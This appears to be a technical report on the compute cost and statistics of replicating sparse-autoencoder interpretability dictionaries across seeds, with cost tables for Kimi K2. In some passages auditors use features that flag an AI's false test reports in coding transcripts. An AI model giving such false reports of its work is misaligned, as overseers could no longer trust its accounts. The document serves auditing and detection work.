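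The widest SAEs, with 4 million features, account for 76% of the training compute, and some of that may be wasted. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs of three sizes on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Dead features, meaning those that never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, made up about 2% of the SAE with 1 million features, 35% of the one with 4 million, and 65% of the one with 34 million. Dense training uses as much compute on a dead feature as on a live one. Better methods reduce the problem, and Gao and colleagues had only 7% dead features in their SAE with 16 million.

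However, dropping the widest SAEs isn't clearly a good way to cut the cost. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed wider SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error at a fixed number of active features, so a million features may be few for a model with a trillion parameters.

The amount of text and the speed of the chips are different, because the researcher can't choose how much text is enough and may not learn how fast the code runs until it is running. The factor of four for speed comes from Chanin's timed SAE runs. Lieberum and colleagues did much better, training an SAE with 131,072 features at 50.8% of the peak speed of Google's own chips, so half of peak is realistic for a team with good engineers.

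The assumption of 3 billion tokens looks more doubtful. Goodfire chose that number for what it called an initial pass. Gemma Scope's SAEs with a million features were trained on 16 billion tokens each, and most of its narrower ones on 8 billion. With 8 billion tokens for the narrowest SAEs in the Kimi grid and 16 billion for the other two widths, the grid would take 74% of the pretraining compute. Scaling down from the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used for 16 million features gives a similar figure, 66%. The 14% estimate assumes that short runs are good enough, but features from different seeds may not yet agree after short runs. About two-thirds to three-quarters of the pretraining compute is a fairer estimate for SAEs trained to the standard of the big public and industrial ones.

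The grid's share of pretraining compute is probably smaller for newer models. *Kimi K3* (2026), the report on the model Moonshot released that July, gives 104 billion active parameters, over three times as many as K2. But the *Kimi K3* model card lists the same activation width as K2, 7,168, and 93 layers, so the same three widths and five seeds would take about 370,000 H100-hours, 1.5 times as many as for K2. The card doesn't give the number of pretraining tokens. If it was also 15.5 trillion, the grid's share would fall from 14% to about 7%. It would fall that much only if K3 didn't need wider dictionaries than K2, but Gao and colleagues' result suggests that it would.

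### A grid of cross-layer transcoders

A CLT covers every layer in one run, so its grid varies only the seed and width. But each run costs far more, because with 61 layers a CLT feature needs 32 directions on average, compared with two for an SAE feature.

Anthropic's largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. One of that size for Kimi K2 would have:

30 million × 7,168 × 32 ≈ 6.9 trillion parameters

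This is more than six times as many as Kimi K2 has. At two bytes each, they would fill the memory of over 170 H100s before training had stored anything else. On 3 billion tokens, one run would take:

6 × 6.9 trillion × 3 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10²³ FLOPs ≈ 70,000 H100-hours

| CLTs for Kimi K2 | H100-hours of training | Cost | Share of pretraining FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, 30 million features, 3 billion tokens | 70,000 | $209,000 | 4% |
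| Five seeds | 348,000 | $1.0 million | 20% |
| Five seeds and three widths (7.5, 30 and 120 million) | 1.83 million | $5.5 million | 107% |
| Five seeds, 30 million features, 16 billion tokens | 1.86 million | $5.6 million | 109% |

The last row uses the number of tokens that Anthropic used for Haiku. Repeating that published design with five seeds on Kimi K2 would cost slightly more than pretraining Kimi K2 did. The harvest is again a small part of the cost, though storing the input and output of every MLP for 3 billion tokens takes 5.2 petabytes.

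These figures assume dense training, and the real cost could be far lower or far higher. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper on DeepMind's second collection, that the cost of dense training grows with the square of the number of layers if each layer has a fixed number of features. Doubling the layers doubles the number of features and roughly doubles the number of layers each feature writes to. They used code that skips the zeros, so the cost grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead.

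The tool has to compute every feature on every token to find which ones are zero, but it can skip nearly everything after that. For the Kimi example, this first step takes two FLOPs per encoder parameter for each token, or about 725 H100-hours in all, a 96th of the dense total. No one should expect to get near this limit, since moving the data and parameters between chips also takes time. Draye and colleagues' measured run took nearly seven times as long as the dense formula gives. At that ratio, a single CLT on Kimi would take almost 500,000 H100-hours. The published evidence doesn't narrow this range much. McDougall and colleagues trained CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and a billion parameters.

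A fair replication of their method would also have to retrain the single-layer tools with new seeds. Training multi-layer tools took so much compute that they started each one from the weights of single-layer tools they had already trained. In one such tool, a crosscoder, the directions still resembled their starting values fairly closely at the end of training. Two CLTs that started from the same single-layer tools would agree partly because of that shared start. For the 30-million-feature example, retraining the single-layer tools adds about 4,300 H100-hours per seed, which is 6% of the compute for a dense CLT run but possibly most of the compute for a very efficient one.

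### How large are the suites that laboratories have built?

A grid with hundreds of runs is plausible, because DeepMind has built two collections of SAEs on that scale. One of them, Gemma Scope, has more than 400 SAEs in its main release and over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity levels. Lieberum and colleagues report that the project used more than 20% as much compute as training GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations.

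GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs. A fifth of that is 6.3 × 10²², or 35,000 H100-hours, and would cost about $106,000 at $3 an hour. Lieberum and colleagues list every width, layer and number of tokens, so we can check the formula for SAE training against the 6.3 × 10²² figure. Their list has about 450 combinations, so 2,000 SAEs would average 4.4 versions of each. Adding up the training compute gives about 5 × 10²² FLOPs, or 16% of GPT-3's. Harvesting, trial runs and any SAEs beyond the first 2,000 could account for the difference.

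The 915-run grid for Kimi K2 would need about seven times Gemma Scope's compute but much less storage. Gemma Scope's activations took up so much space because the team stored four bytes per number, collected activations from three places in each layer, and used at least 8 billion tokens for most SAEs. With the same choices, Kimi K2's activations for 8 billion tokens would fill 42 petabytes. Training SAEs at all three places instead of only on the residual stream would triple the number of runs and bring even the lower-compute version of the grid to about 43% of pretraining compute.

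Neither collection includes its widest SAEs at every layer. In Gemma Scope, the SAEs with a million features cover only three layers in each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and in the second collection they cover four layers per model. If the Kimi grid included its SAEs with 4 million features at four layers instead of 61, it would take 71,000 H100-hours instead of 244,000.

Google DeepMind's announcement of the second collection, *Gemma Scope 2* (19 December 2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as for the first, and more than a trillion trained parameters. The collection covers Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. DeepMind hasn't published a figure for compute. If each tool was trained on 8 billion tokens, a trillion parameters would take 4.8 × 10²² FLOPs, or 27,000 H100-hours. The actual parameter count could be well over a trillion, which would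 raise the total, although efficient code for the multi-layer tools would have saved some compute.

These totals mostly reflect breadth, since the first collection has a single seed and the second has extra seeds for only a small part of its tools. Training 4.4 sparsity levels per combination in Gemma Scope took as much compute as training 4.4 seeds would have, so DeepMind could instead have trained each SAE at one sparsity level with four seeds. Other researchers would then have had stability estimates for every layer, but no choice of sparsity.

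### Would finding every feature cost more than training the model?

In *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (21 May 2024), Anthropic wrote that the compute needed to find a full set of features with its methods at the time would "vastly exceed the compute used to train the model". The post accompanied Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet, which covered only the model's middle layer. The researchers thought it quite likely that the total number of features was orders of magnitude larger than the number they had found.

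Anthropic hasn't published Sonnet's size, but we can test the claim on Kimi K2. Training SAEs on all 61 layers, with one seed and 3 billion tokens, would take as much compute as pretraining if each SAE had about 193 million features. If the number of tokens has to grow with the number of features, 25 million features per SAE would be enough to match pretraining. Training a copy of Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 SAE on each layer, with 16 million features and 40 billion tokens, would take 116% of the compute used for pretraining.

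If a full set needs ten times as many features per layer as the 34 million in Anthropic's largest SAE of 2024, training on 3 billion tokens would take 1.7 times as much compute as pretraining, which is more but not vastly more. If the number of tokens grew as well, training would take over 70 times as much. That assumes Gao and colleagues' rule still holds far beyond the widths they tested, which it may not. Anthropic's remark is therefore plausible for dense training, but how far the compute would exceed pretraining depends on how much text the rare features need.

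Even the 16-million-feature SAE was far from complete. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

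## How many runs are enough?

Training another SAE with a million features on one layer of Kimi K2 would take about 152 H100-hours, or $456, once the activations are on disk. Two extra runs would cost about $900, and 59 would cost about $27,000. Either number can be right, because checking a claim about a whole dictionary takes far fewer runs than checking a claim about one of its features.

### Averages over a whole dictionary

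Comparing two runs tests every feature once. If 75% of 16,384 features have a match, and each feature's result is independent of the others, the standard error of that 75% is:

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 16,384) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points

The formula doesn't account for whole runs turning out unusually well or badly. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* offers a rough check by reporting the share of features in an SAE that had a match in every larger SAE, for two seeds at each of three widths. The shares were 59.2% and 57.2% at a width of 512, 72.6% and 72.7% at 4,096, and 48.5% and 48.8% at 32,768. The formula predicts differences of about this size for dictionaries this large, so these results show little sign of extra variation between runs.

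With only two runs, an overlap of 75% could mean that every feature has a 75% chance of reappearing in each new run, or that three-quarters of the features always reappear and the rest never do. A third run helps distinguish these cases, because the share of features with a match in both of the other runs would be about 56% in the first case and 75% in the second.

Three runs are still too few to tell reliably which individual features are stable. Lim and colleagues call a feature stable if it has a match in both other runs, but a feature with only a 0.8 chance of reappearing in each run would pass that test 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). The share of features they found stable on Pythia 70M, also 64%, therefore isn't comparable with the 52% that Gerasimov and colleagues found on GPT-2 by requiring 91 matches in 95 runs.

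More seeds also help when the difference of interest is small. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, measured the overall difference between dictionaries, giving more weight to features that activate strongly. With five seeds, the standard error was 0.0038 from the seeds and 0.0018 from the choice of evaluation documents. If the two sources are independent, the seeds account for 82% of the variance. Using four times as many documents would then reduce the total error by only about 7%, while using twice as many seeds would reduce it by about 23%.

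### One chosen feature

For a single feature, each new run gives one yes or no. If its reappearance probability is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of a match in all N new runs is *p* to the power N. The 95% lower limit is the value of *p* at which this chance is exactly 5%, since a smaller *p* would make a perfect record even less likely:

lower limit = 0.05^(1/N)

The same reasoning gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/N) for a feature with no match in any run.

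| New runs | Match in every run: *p* is at least | Match in all but one: *p* is at least | No match in any run: *p* is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| 59 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.05 |

With three extra SAEs, the auditors could therefore show only that their feature reappears at least 37% of the time. Showing that a feature reappears at least 95% of the time takes at least 59 runs, or 93 if the feature is missing from one of them. Some of the features that Gerasimov and colleagues call stable fall short of that standard, because 91 matches in 95 runs give a lower limit of 91%.

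These limits assume that nothing is known about the feature beforehand, which is often too strict. Suppose that 52% of features are stable and reappear 99% of the time, 10% reappear 2% of the time, and the other 38% reappear 61% of the time, which roughly matches the GPT-2 results. If a randomly chosen feature has a match in both of two new runs, the chance that it is stable is 78%. With matches in all of five new runs, the chance is 94%. The real figures would be lower, because many GPT-2 features are just below the cut-off for stable features and five runs aren't enough to distinguish them from those just above it. The share of features in each group also has to come from a similar SAE on a similar model, and nobody has published these shares for a frontier model.

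The last column of the table applies to searches that find nothing. If the auditors search five new dictionaries and find no worrying feature, the chance that a sixth would contain one could still be as high as 45%. Results from Paulo and Belrose suggest that each new dictionary keeps adding features that earlier ones lacked. Even in the last of their nine SAEs on Pythia 160M, 35% of the features had no counterpart in the other eight, so an auditor who had searched those eight would not have seen roughly 11,500 of the features in the ninth.

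Claims about circuits are even harder to check. If a circuit passes through five features that each independently reappear in 90% of runs, all five reappear together in only 59%. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained SAEs on two neighbouring layers of Pythia 70M with six seeds and calculated how strongly each feature in the earlier layer affects each one in the later layer. Combinations of one run's features could reproduce 85% of another run's effects, measured by squared size. The figure fell to 47% when Li allowed only the features that were active in the run supplying them. Most of the loss came from features that ranked just below the top *k*, which are the only ones a TopK SAE keeps. Someone who compares two graphs node by node may therefore count a step as missing when the second SAE could represent it but left it just below the cut-off.

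### When the feature was chosen for being striking

Researchers usually choose a feature because it seems important, then check whether it reappears in new runs. The limits in the table still hold if they choose the feature before looking at any new run and leave the original run out of the count. Counting the original run would turn two matches out of two into three out of three and raise the lower limit from 0.22 to 0.37 without any new evidence.

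The limits fail if researchers test many features and report the ones that did best. Suppose they test 100 features that each reappear half the time. Each feature has a 3% chance of having a match in all five new runs, so about three will have one every time, and the chance that at least one feature does is 96%. Each of those would seem to have a reappearance probability of at least 0.55. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of features tested. With 100 features, the lower limit after five perfect runs falls to 0.22, and raising it to 0.95 takes 149 perfect runs.

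Selecting a feature for its high score also tends to overstate that score. If 1,000 features each truly flag 80% of false test reports, the best of them will probably flag about 92 in a sample of 100. On fresh transcripts, the same feature would flag about 80%, even with the same SAE. A researcher who saw that drop after retraining might mistakenly attribute it to the new seed.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* shows how to avoid most of these problems. Its author, also Li, sampled 128 features from each of five SAEs before measuring the effect of removing any of them, and fixed the pass mark in advance. Li used a separate trial setting to tune a rule for predicting which pairs would pass, then froze the rule before measuring the main settings. Li scored the results on images that weren't used to train any SAE, and again on 500 new images that weren't used for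 training or fitting. Li also marked every analysis added later. Each setting has 2,560 matched pairs, but they all come from the same five SAEs, so they are much weaker evidence about a sixth seed than 2,560 independent runs would be.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

Fixing the number of runs in advance wastes compute on features that fail to reappear in early runs. But researchers can't recalculate the lower limit after each run and stop once it is high enough, because chance alone will eventually push the limit above a feature's true reappearance probability.

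The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets researchers decide after each run whether to stop. It compares two possible rates, for example that the feature reappears in 95% of runs or in only 50%, using a score that starts at 1. If the feature reappears in a run, the score is multiplied by 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9. If it doesn't, the score is multiplied by 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1. Researchers stop and choose 95% if the score reaches 20, or 50% if it falls to 1/20. If one of the two rates is correct, the chance of choosing the other is at most 5%, however many runs the test takes.

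| Results so far | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 matches | 13.0 | Train another |
| 5 matches | 24.8 | Stop: the feature reappears reliably |
| 8 matches, 1 miss | 17.0 | Train another |
| 9 matches, 1 miss | 32.3 | Stop: the feature reappears reliably |
| 2 matches, 2 misses | 0.04 | Stop: it doesn't |
| 3 matches, 2 misses | 0.07 | Train another |

Suppose the auditors' feature has a match in the first two new runs, none in the third, and a match in each of the next seven. They would stop after the tenth run. If the fourth run had also lacked a match, they would have stopped there and saved the cost of six runs, about $2,700 at the Kimi price. On average the test takes about 6 runs if the true probability is 0.95 and between 4 and 5 if it is 0.50. A plan with a fixed number of runs and the same error limits needs 11.

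The test is poorly suited to features whose reappearance probability lies between the two values. At a probability of about 0.78, the score has no tendency to rise or fall, so the test may take many runs, and neither value it could select is correct. The auditors should therefore set a maximum number of runs beforehand and report the result as undecided if they reach it. Training one run at a time also takes more calendar time, although they could train two or three at once and update the score after each batch.

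### Dividing a budget among seeds, layers and widths

Some claims cover many layers, such as a claim about how well SAE features detect false reports across the whole model. The budget then has to pay for both layers and seeds. Suppose researchers train S seeds on each of L layers, which they choose at random. Let V_L be the variance between layers and V_S the variance between seeds on the same layer. The variance and cost of the overall average are:

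variance = V_L / L + V_S / (L × S)

cost = L × (c_L + S × c_S)

Here c_S is the cost of one training run, and c_L is the cost of starting on a new layer, such as trial runs to find good settings. For a fixed budget, the number of seeds per layer that makes the variance smallest is:

S = √[(c_L / c_S) × (V_S / V_L)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector's accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between layers and 10 between seeds, and that starting on a layer costs as much as four runs. The formula gives √(4 × 100/25) = 4 seeds per layer. With a budget equal to the cost of 40 runs, the choices include:

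| Seeds per layer | Layers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4.0 points |
| 4 | 5 | 3.2 points |
| 16 | 2 | 4.0 points |

Using half or twice the optimal number of seeds per layer would raise the error by only about 6%. This tolerance is useful because small pilots estimate variance poorly. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to about six times it.

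Published figures suggest that the share of stable features in a dictionary varies more between layers than between seeds. In the GPT-2 results from Gerasimov and colleagues, the share was 34%, 45% and 48% at three layers, a standard deviation of 7.5 points. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports a similar kind of share that differed by at most two points between seeds, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. These standard deviations come from different models and measures, but they are far apart. Even if starting on a layer uses as much of the budget as four runs, the formula gives less than one seed per layer, so researchers should train only as many seeds as a comparison needs and use the rest of the budget for more layers.

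The effect of width on the stable share is less predictable. At layer 7 of GPT-2, the share's standard deviation across three widths was less than one percentage point. At the same layer of Pythia 160M, it was 13 points across widths, compared with 5 points across layers at the narrowest width.

Widths also differ in price. If researchers want an average over a few chosen widths, each with equal weight, the number of seeds at each width should be proportional to:

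(standard deviation between seeds) / √(cost of one run)

For Kimi K2, a run takes 38 H100-hours at the narrowest of the three widths, 152 at the middle one and 608 at the widest. If results vary equally between seeds at every width, the numbers of seeds should be in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, from narrowest to widest. Using eight, four and two seeds would take 2,128 H100-hours per layer and give 12.5% lower variance than three seeds at each width, which would take 2,394. If the widest SAE varied twice as much as the others, it should get four seeds instead of two.

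For a claim about one feature at one known layer, however, the whole budget should go to training runs with different seeds at that layer, apart from any runs needed to check for feature splitting at another width.

### Changing more than the seed

All these calculations treat runs as independent draws, but most published runs, including those of Paulo and Belrose and of Gerasimov and colleagues, use the same training text in the same order. Lim and colleagues, who did the same, warn that a shared order makes features easier to match. If a feature reappears in all 59 such runs, that shows only that it nearly always reappears when a new SAE is trained on the same text in the same order.

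Li's Pythia SAEs suggest that, in at least some set-ups, reordering the training data changes most features even when the starting weights are the same. Two SAEs that differed only in data order matched on just 30% of their features at a cosine of 0.9, compared with 20% for runs with different starting weights. This conflicts with the 84% in the PaliGemma 2 comparison, where the runs apparently also shared their starting weights. Li's result comes from one pair, though, and the SAEs were trained on only 200 million tokens, which may have left many features unsettled.

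*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) studied the same problem in ordinary machine learning, using five tasks, including image classification and sentiment prediction. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues retrained each model 200 times for each source of randomness while holding the others fixed. Resampling the data caused the most variation in test scores. The starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the data.

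They also explain why repeating only part of the procedure stops helping. If each run's result has variance V and any two runs have a correlation of ρ because of what they share, the average of *k* runs has variance:

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρV

The first term shrinks as *k* grows, but the second approaches ρV. With a correlation of 0.5, even 100 runs are only about as good as two independent ones. In the paper's experiments, changing only the starting weights never did better than about two ideal runs, regardless of the number of repeats.

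An ideal run in this sense repeats everything, including the search for good training settings. A hundred of them took 1,070 hours. Bouthillier and colleagues then did the search once and varied everything else together, which took 21 hours, or 51 times less compute. This took no more compute than varying the starting weights alone. On the task where it worked best, the result was as precise as 100 ideal runs, but on the worst task it was only as precise as about two.

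These numbers come from test scores rather than SAE features, so they may not apply to SAEs, but the formula does. For an SAE, changing the data order along with the seed takes almost no extra compute if the activations are already stored. Using new text takes more. On one layer of Kimi K2, harvesting fresh activations for every run would raise the compute per run from 152 H100-hours to 632. Harvesting twice as much text once and training each run on a different random half would take less compute. If a feature disappeared, finding out which change caused it would take further runs that change one thing at a time.

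Bouthillier and colleagues also estimated how many runs it takes to show that one method is better than another. In their simulations, comparing a single run of each method missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. They recommend testing whether one method beats the other in at least 75% of paired runs, and they calculate that 29 runs of each method are enough to keep false positives and false negatives at 5%. If the better method won only 60% of the time, their formula would require 181 runs of each. Comparisons that train each SAE design with three seeds can detect only much larger differences.

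### Pooling features from several runs

Researchers with several runs can also combine them. Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from the most reproducible features of many others, judging reproducibility only by how often a feature reappeared among the source runs. They tuned the new SAE on about 2 million tokens, compared with a billion for each source SAE.

Among pools of 4, 10 and 96 source SAEs, even the smallest was enough for features with high reappearance probabilities to dominate the selection, and larger pools reduced the unstable share further. Selecting a mostly stable set of features takes fewer runs than the 59 needed to show that an individual feature is stable. A feature present in all four source SAEs has a match in three other runs, which guarantees a reappearance probability of only 0.37. Some of the selected features will therefore be less stable than they look, but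 among thousands of features those mistakes barely change the overall share.

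## Can each replication run be made cheaper?

Showing that a single feature is stable can take dozens of runs, so making each run cheaper allows more seeds on the same budget. But most ways of saving compute also change the SAE. If that change makes features look more or less reproducible than they would in full-cost runs, adding seeds makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

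### Stopping early

An SAE trained on a tenth of the text takes a tenth of the training compute. Gerasimov and colleagues tested the effect on stability by repeating their GPT-2 experiment with training lengths from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell quickly at first, was about 10% at a billion tokens, the length of their main experiments, and levelled off near 8%. The share of stable features kept rising, though more and more slowly. Long training therefore seems to help mainly the features in between, which some runs find and others miss.

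Lim and colleagues saved their Pythia 70M SAEs at six points between 50 million and a billion tokens. A feature was stable if it had a match in both other runs and unstable if it had a match in neither. Of the features in these two groups, 15% were stable at 50 million tokens and 76% at a billion. With 64 or 128 active features per token, stability rose slowly, then steeply, then slowly again, but with 256 it stayed near zero throughout, so longer training doesn't make up for a badly chosen sparsity level.

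Someone who stopped at 50 million tokens would conclude that most features were products of the random seed. Short runs are still useful for some purposes because their errors are mostly missed matches. Two features rarely reach a cosine similarity of 0.7 by chance, so a match in a short run is good evidence for a feature, but a missing match is only weak evidence against it.

To decide when to stop training, researchers can train two SAEs from different seeds, compare them at regular intervals, and continue until the overlap stops rising. This is a better guide than the usual measures of quality, which don't show when it is safe to stop. Ghosh and colleagues trained four types of SAE on three language models, with between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Reconstruction was often close to its final level after a small part of the training, but the number of matching features kept growing.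 In Chanin's runs, scores on two of the standard benchmark tests (targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, each with 500 features removed) fell as training went on, so anyone who relied on them would stop almost immediately.

The amount of text needed also depends on the width. Lim and colleagues' SAEs had 8,192 features. One with a million features is 128 times as wide, and by the rule that Gao and colleagues fitted on GPT-4 it would need about 23 times as many tokens:

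128⁰·⁶⁵ ≈ 23

By that rule, the 3 billion tokens that Goodfire collected from Kimi K2 Thinking correspond to about 130 million in the Pythia experiment, and matching the billion-token SAEs would take about 23 billion. The rule is only a rough guide, and the real requirement may be higher because features settle later than the loss.

### Retraining only part of the grid

Researchers checking a claim about one layer can skip the other layers without biasing the result. If the claim covers the whole model, they can train on a sample of layers, but the sample should be random or evenly spaced. In GPT-2, the stable share rises with depth, so a sample of late layers would make the whole model look more reproducible than it is.

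Comparing only the features that a claim uses doesn't reduce the cost of training, but it avoids the cost of labelling. Labelling a million features on Kimi K2 would cost more than the training run. Limiting the comparison this way introduces no bias if the researchers chose the features before looking at the new runs, but it doesn't work for repeating a search that found nothing.

Using a narrower dictionary saves more compute. Cutting the width to a quarter cuts training compute to a quarter, or to about a tenth if the number of tokens also shrinks according to Gao and colleagues' rule. But overlap between seeds usually rises as dictionaries get narrower. Li's Pythia SAEs with 2,048 features shared 31% of them at a cosine of 0.9, compared with 20% for those with 16,384 features, though the wider SAEs had trained on twice as many activations and the two sets differed in how many features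 could be active at once. A laboratory that replicated a wide SAE with narrow ones would probably overstate how reproducible the wide one was. It can also understate the reproducibility of a rare feature, because a narrow dictionary may have no room for it.

Researchers could also harvest activations from less text and train on them several times, which reduces the harvesting but not the training. Li tried an extreme version, with many passes over only 12,288 activations. Two SAEs of the narrow type shared 0.3% of their features, and two of the wide type shared about 0.004%. The wide SAEs had more features than there were activations to learn from, so there was little to make them learn the same features. Two or three passes over a few billion activations would be far less extreme, and Li's result doesn't show whether such limited repetition does harm.

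Training the new SAE on text from a single domain can reduce the number of tokens needed when the claim concerns that domain. Suppose false test reports are ten times as common in coding transcripts as in general text. Then 300 million tokens of transcripts contain as many examples as 3 billion tokens of general text. But if the auditors trained their original SAE on general text and the new one lacks their feature, either the seed or the text could be responsible. To separate the two causes, the auditors would have to train several SAEs on the transcripts with different seeds and compare them with one another. This would show whether SAEs trained on coding transcripts reliably find the feature, but not whether the original SAE found it by luck.

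### One SAE for several layers

Because neighbouring layers have similar activations, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, train one SAE for each group of similar layers.

They ran 10 million tokens through the model and measured the average angle between the activations at each pair of layers. They then merged the most similar layers into groups, step by step. To choose the number of groups, they took the largest angle within each group, averaged these over the groups, and used the fewest groups that kept the average below 36 degrees. They trained each group's SAE on a billion activations drawn at random from the group's layers.

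If A is the compute for the harvest, C the compute for training one SAE, L the number of layers and G the number of groups, the share of compute saved is:

saving = 1 − (A + G × C) / (A + L × C)

The saving was 42.5% on Pythia 160M, where 11 layers formed six groups, and about 53% on both Pythia 410M (23 layers in nine groups) and Pythia 1B (15 layers in six groups). These counts exclude the last layer, which needed its own SAE in all three models. Grouping left about 1.5 percentage points more of the variance unexplained, but this was still better than spending the same compute on a narrower SAE for every layer.

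The method could save a lot of compute on a grid that covers a whole model. If Kimi K2's 61 layers formed 24 groups, about the same proportion as in the two larger Pythia models, five seeds would take 18,700 H100-hours instead of 46,800. The method saves nothing on a check of one layer, because that layer is its own group.

The effect on reproducibility is unclear, because Ghilardi and colleagues didn't compare seeds. An SAE that covers four layers is trained on only a quarter as many activations from each, so features specific to one layer get less training and might match less often across seeds. A group SAE is also a different tool from the single-layer SAE behind most published findings, so researchers who use group SAEs for replication should use them for the original run too.

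### Cheaper arithmetic

Gao and colleagues' code skips most multiplications by zero, which could in theory make training up to six times as fast. The resulting SAE is the same apart from rounding, so the replication has no new bias.

Storing numbers with fewer bits does change the SAE slightly. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire at Goodfire, compared eleven ways of doing this on one layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Qwen2.5-3B, using SAEs with 32,768 features and 500 million training tokens. Training normally uses 32 bits for each weight. Adam, the usual training algorithm, also stores two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares.

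Using 16 bits for the weights, or 8 bits for the multiplications, made almost no difference. Using 8 bits for Adam's averages increased the reconstruction error, but only on unusual inputs. The SAEs weren't trained on the first token of each text, where Gemma's activations are about 14 times as large as normal. On these tokens, the error was 23 times as large as with full precision. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that small updates aren't always lost, reduced the error to about twice the full-precision level and added only 1.6% to the training time.

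The standard probing benchmark didn't detect the problem. Using 8-bit averages lowered the score by 0.0027, less than the 0.0056 spread between full-precision runs with different seeds. Scores also barely change with the amount of training. Twelve low-precision SAEs, with three widths and between 114 million and 909 million training tokens, all scored between 0.775 and 0.792. Over much the same range of training lengths, Lim and colleagues saw stability rise steeply on Pythia. An unchanged benchmark score therefore doesn't show that a cheaper method preserves reproducibility. chanind-goodfire didn't report how well features matched between seeds, but trained SAEs with three seeds both at full precision and with 8-bit averages, so checking would take almost no extra compute.

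SAEs with learned thresholds, such as JumpReLU, need more care. With identical settings, one had 17 active features per token at full precision and 70 with 8-bit averages. A replication that changed the precision would also have changed the sparsity, which affects how many features match. Keeping the thresholds' averages at full precision largely fixed this, although the evidence comes from a single seed.

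Lower precision mainly saves memory. With 262,144 features on Gemma, 16-bit weights and 8-bit averages used 45% as much memory as full precision and made training 1.41 times as fast. A million-feature SAE for Kimi K2 has about 15 billion parameters. Its weights, gradients and averages would take 240 gigabytes at full precision but 90 gigabytes at lower precision, so training could use fewer chips at once. The Kimi estimates already assume half of the H100's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, so the speed-up shouldn't count as a further saving. On Gemma, the measured times imply about 17% of that peak at full precision and 24% at lower precision.

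### Starting from an existing dictionary

Most of the work in training an SAE goes into finding good directions, so starting from a trained dictionary greatly shortens training. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows this for a related method that alternates between fitting feature strengths and updating directions. In a test with 100 features, the method scored 0.87 at recovering the true features when it started from a TopK SAE's directions, and 0.94 after five rounds of updates. From random directions, it started at 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds to get as far. The SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues built from pooled features likewise needed only a five-hundredth of the usual training.

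For replication, though, the new run has to be able to miss the feature. If it starts with the feature already in its dictionary, finding it there at the end is no surprise. Suppose 80% of features stay close to where they started, and the others would reappear 30% of the time. The measured overlap would be:

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.86

These numbers are invented, but Li's SAEs show the same effect with random starting weights. The two that shared starting weights began with identical features, and their overlap fell to 30% during training. The overlap between SAEs with different starting weights rose to 20%. Stopping early therefore makes independent runs look too different and runs with a shared start look too similar. Features that start from a trained dictionary probably change less than features that start from random weights, because changing them would usually increase the loss.

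Runs that share a starting point can still provide evidence against a feature. If the feature drifts away from its earlier direction when training continues on new text, an independent run is unlikely to settle on that direction.

Researchers can also continue each seed from its own earlier checkpoint, which keeps the runs independent and avoids repeating the first part of training. Anyone who may want to do this should save a checkpoint before the learning rate starts to fall, because an SAE trained through that decline isn't equivalent to one stopped partway through a longer run. The learning rate for Chanin's SAEs, for example, fell over the last fifth of the run.

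### Using a smaller model as a stand-in

Chanin's SAE for Gemma 2 2B would cost about $36 to train, compared with $1,900 for a first SAE on Kimi K2. If findings about reproducibility carried over from small models to large ones, researchers could do nearly all their replication on the small ones.

The share of stable features in small models may carry over to larger ones to some extent. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from the middle of each model, using dictionaries 16 times as wide as the residual stream. After a billion tokens, 64% of features were stable on Pythia 70M and 67% on Pythia 160M. The shares were 56% on Pythia 410M and 57% on GPT-2, but those SAEs were trained on half as many tokens. All four models are tiny by current standards, though. Kimi K2 has over 2,000 times as many parameters as the largest.

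The direction of the bias is also uncertain. Results from Paulo and Belrose suggest that a smaller stand-in would be too optimistic, while those from Gerasimov and colleagues at a fixed width mostly suggest the opposite.

Individual findings are much harder to transfer. The smaller model would have to represent the same concept, at a layer that researchers can match to the original one. The SAEs for both models would have to be wide enough, and trained on enough text, to find that concept. The feature's reappearance probability would also have to be similar in the two models. Researchers could test this last condition by measuring the probability for many features that both models have.

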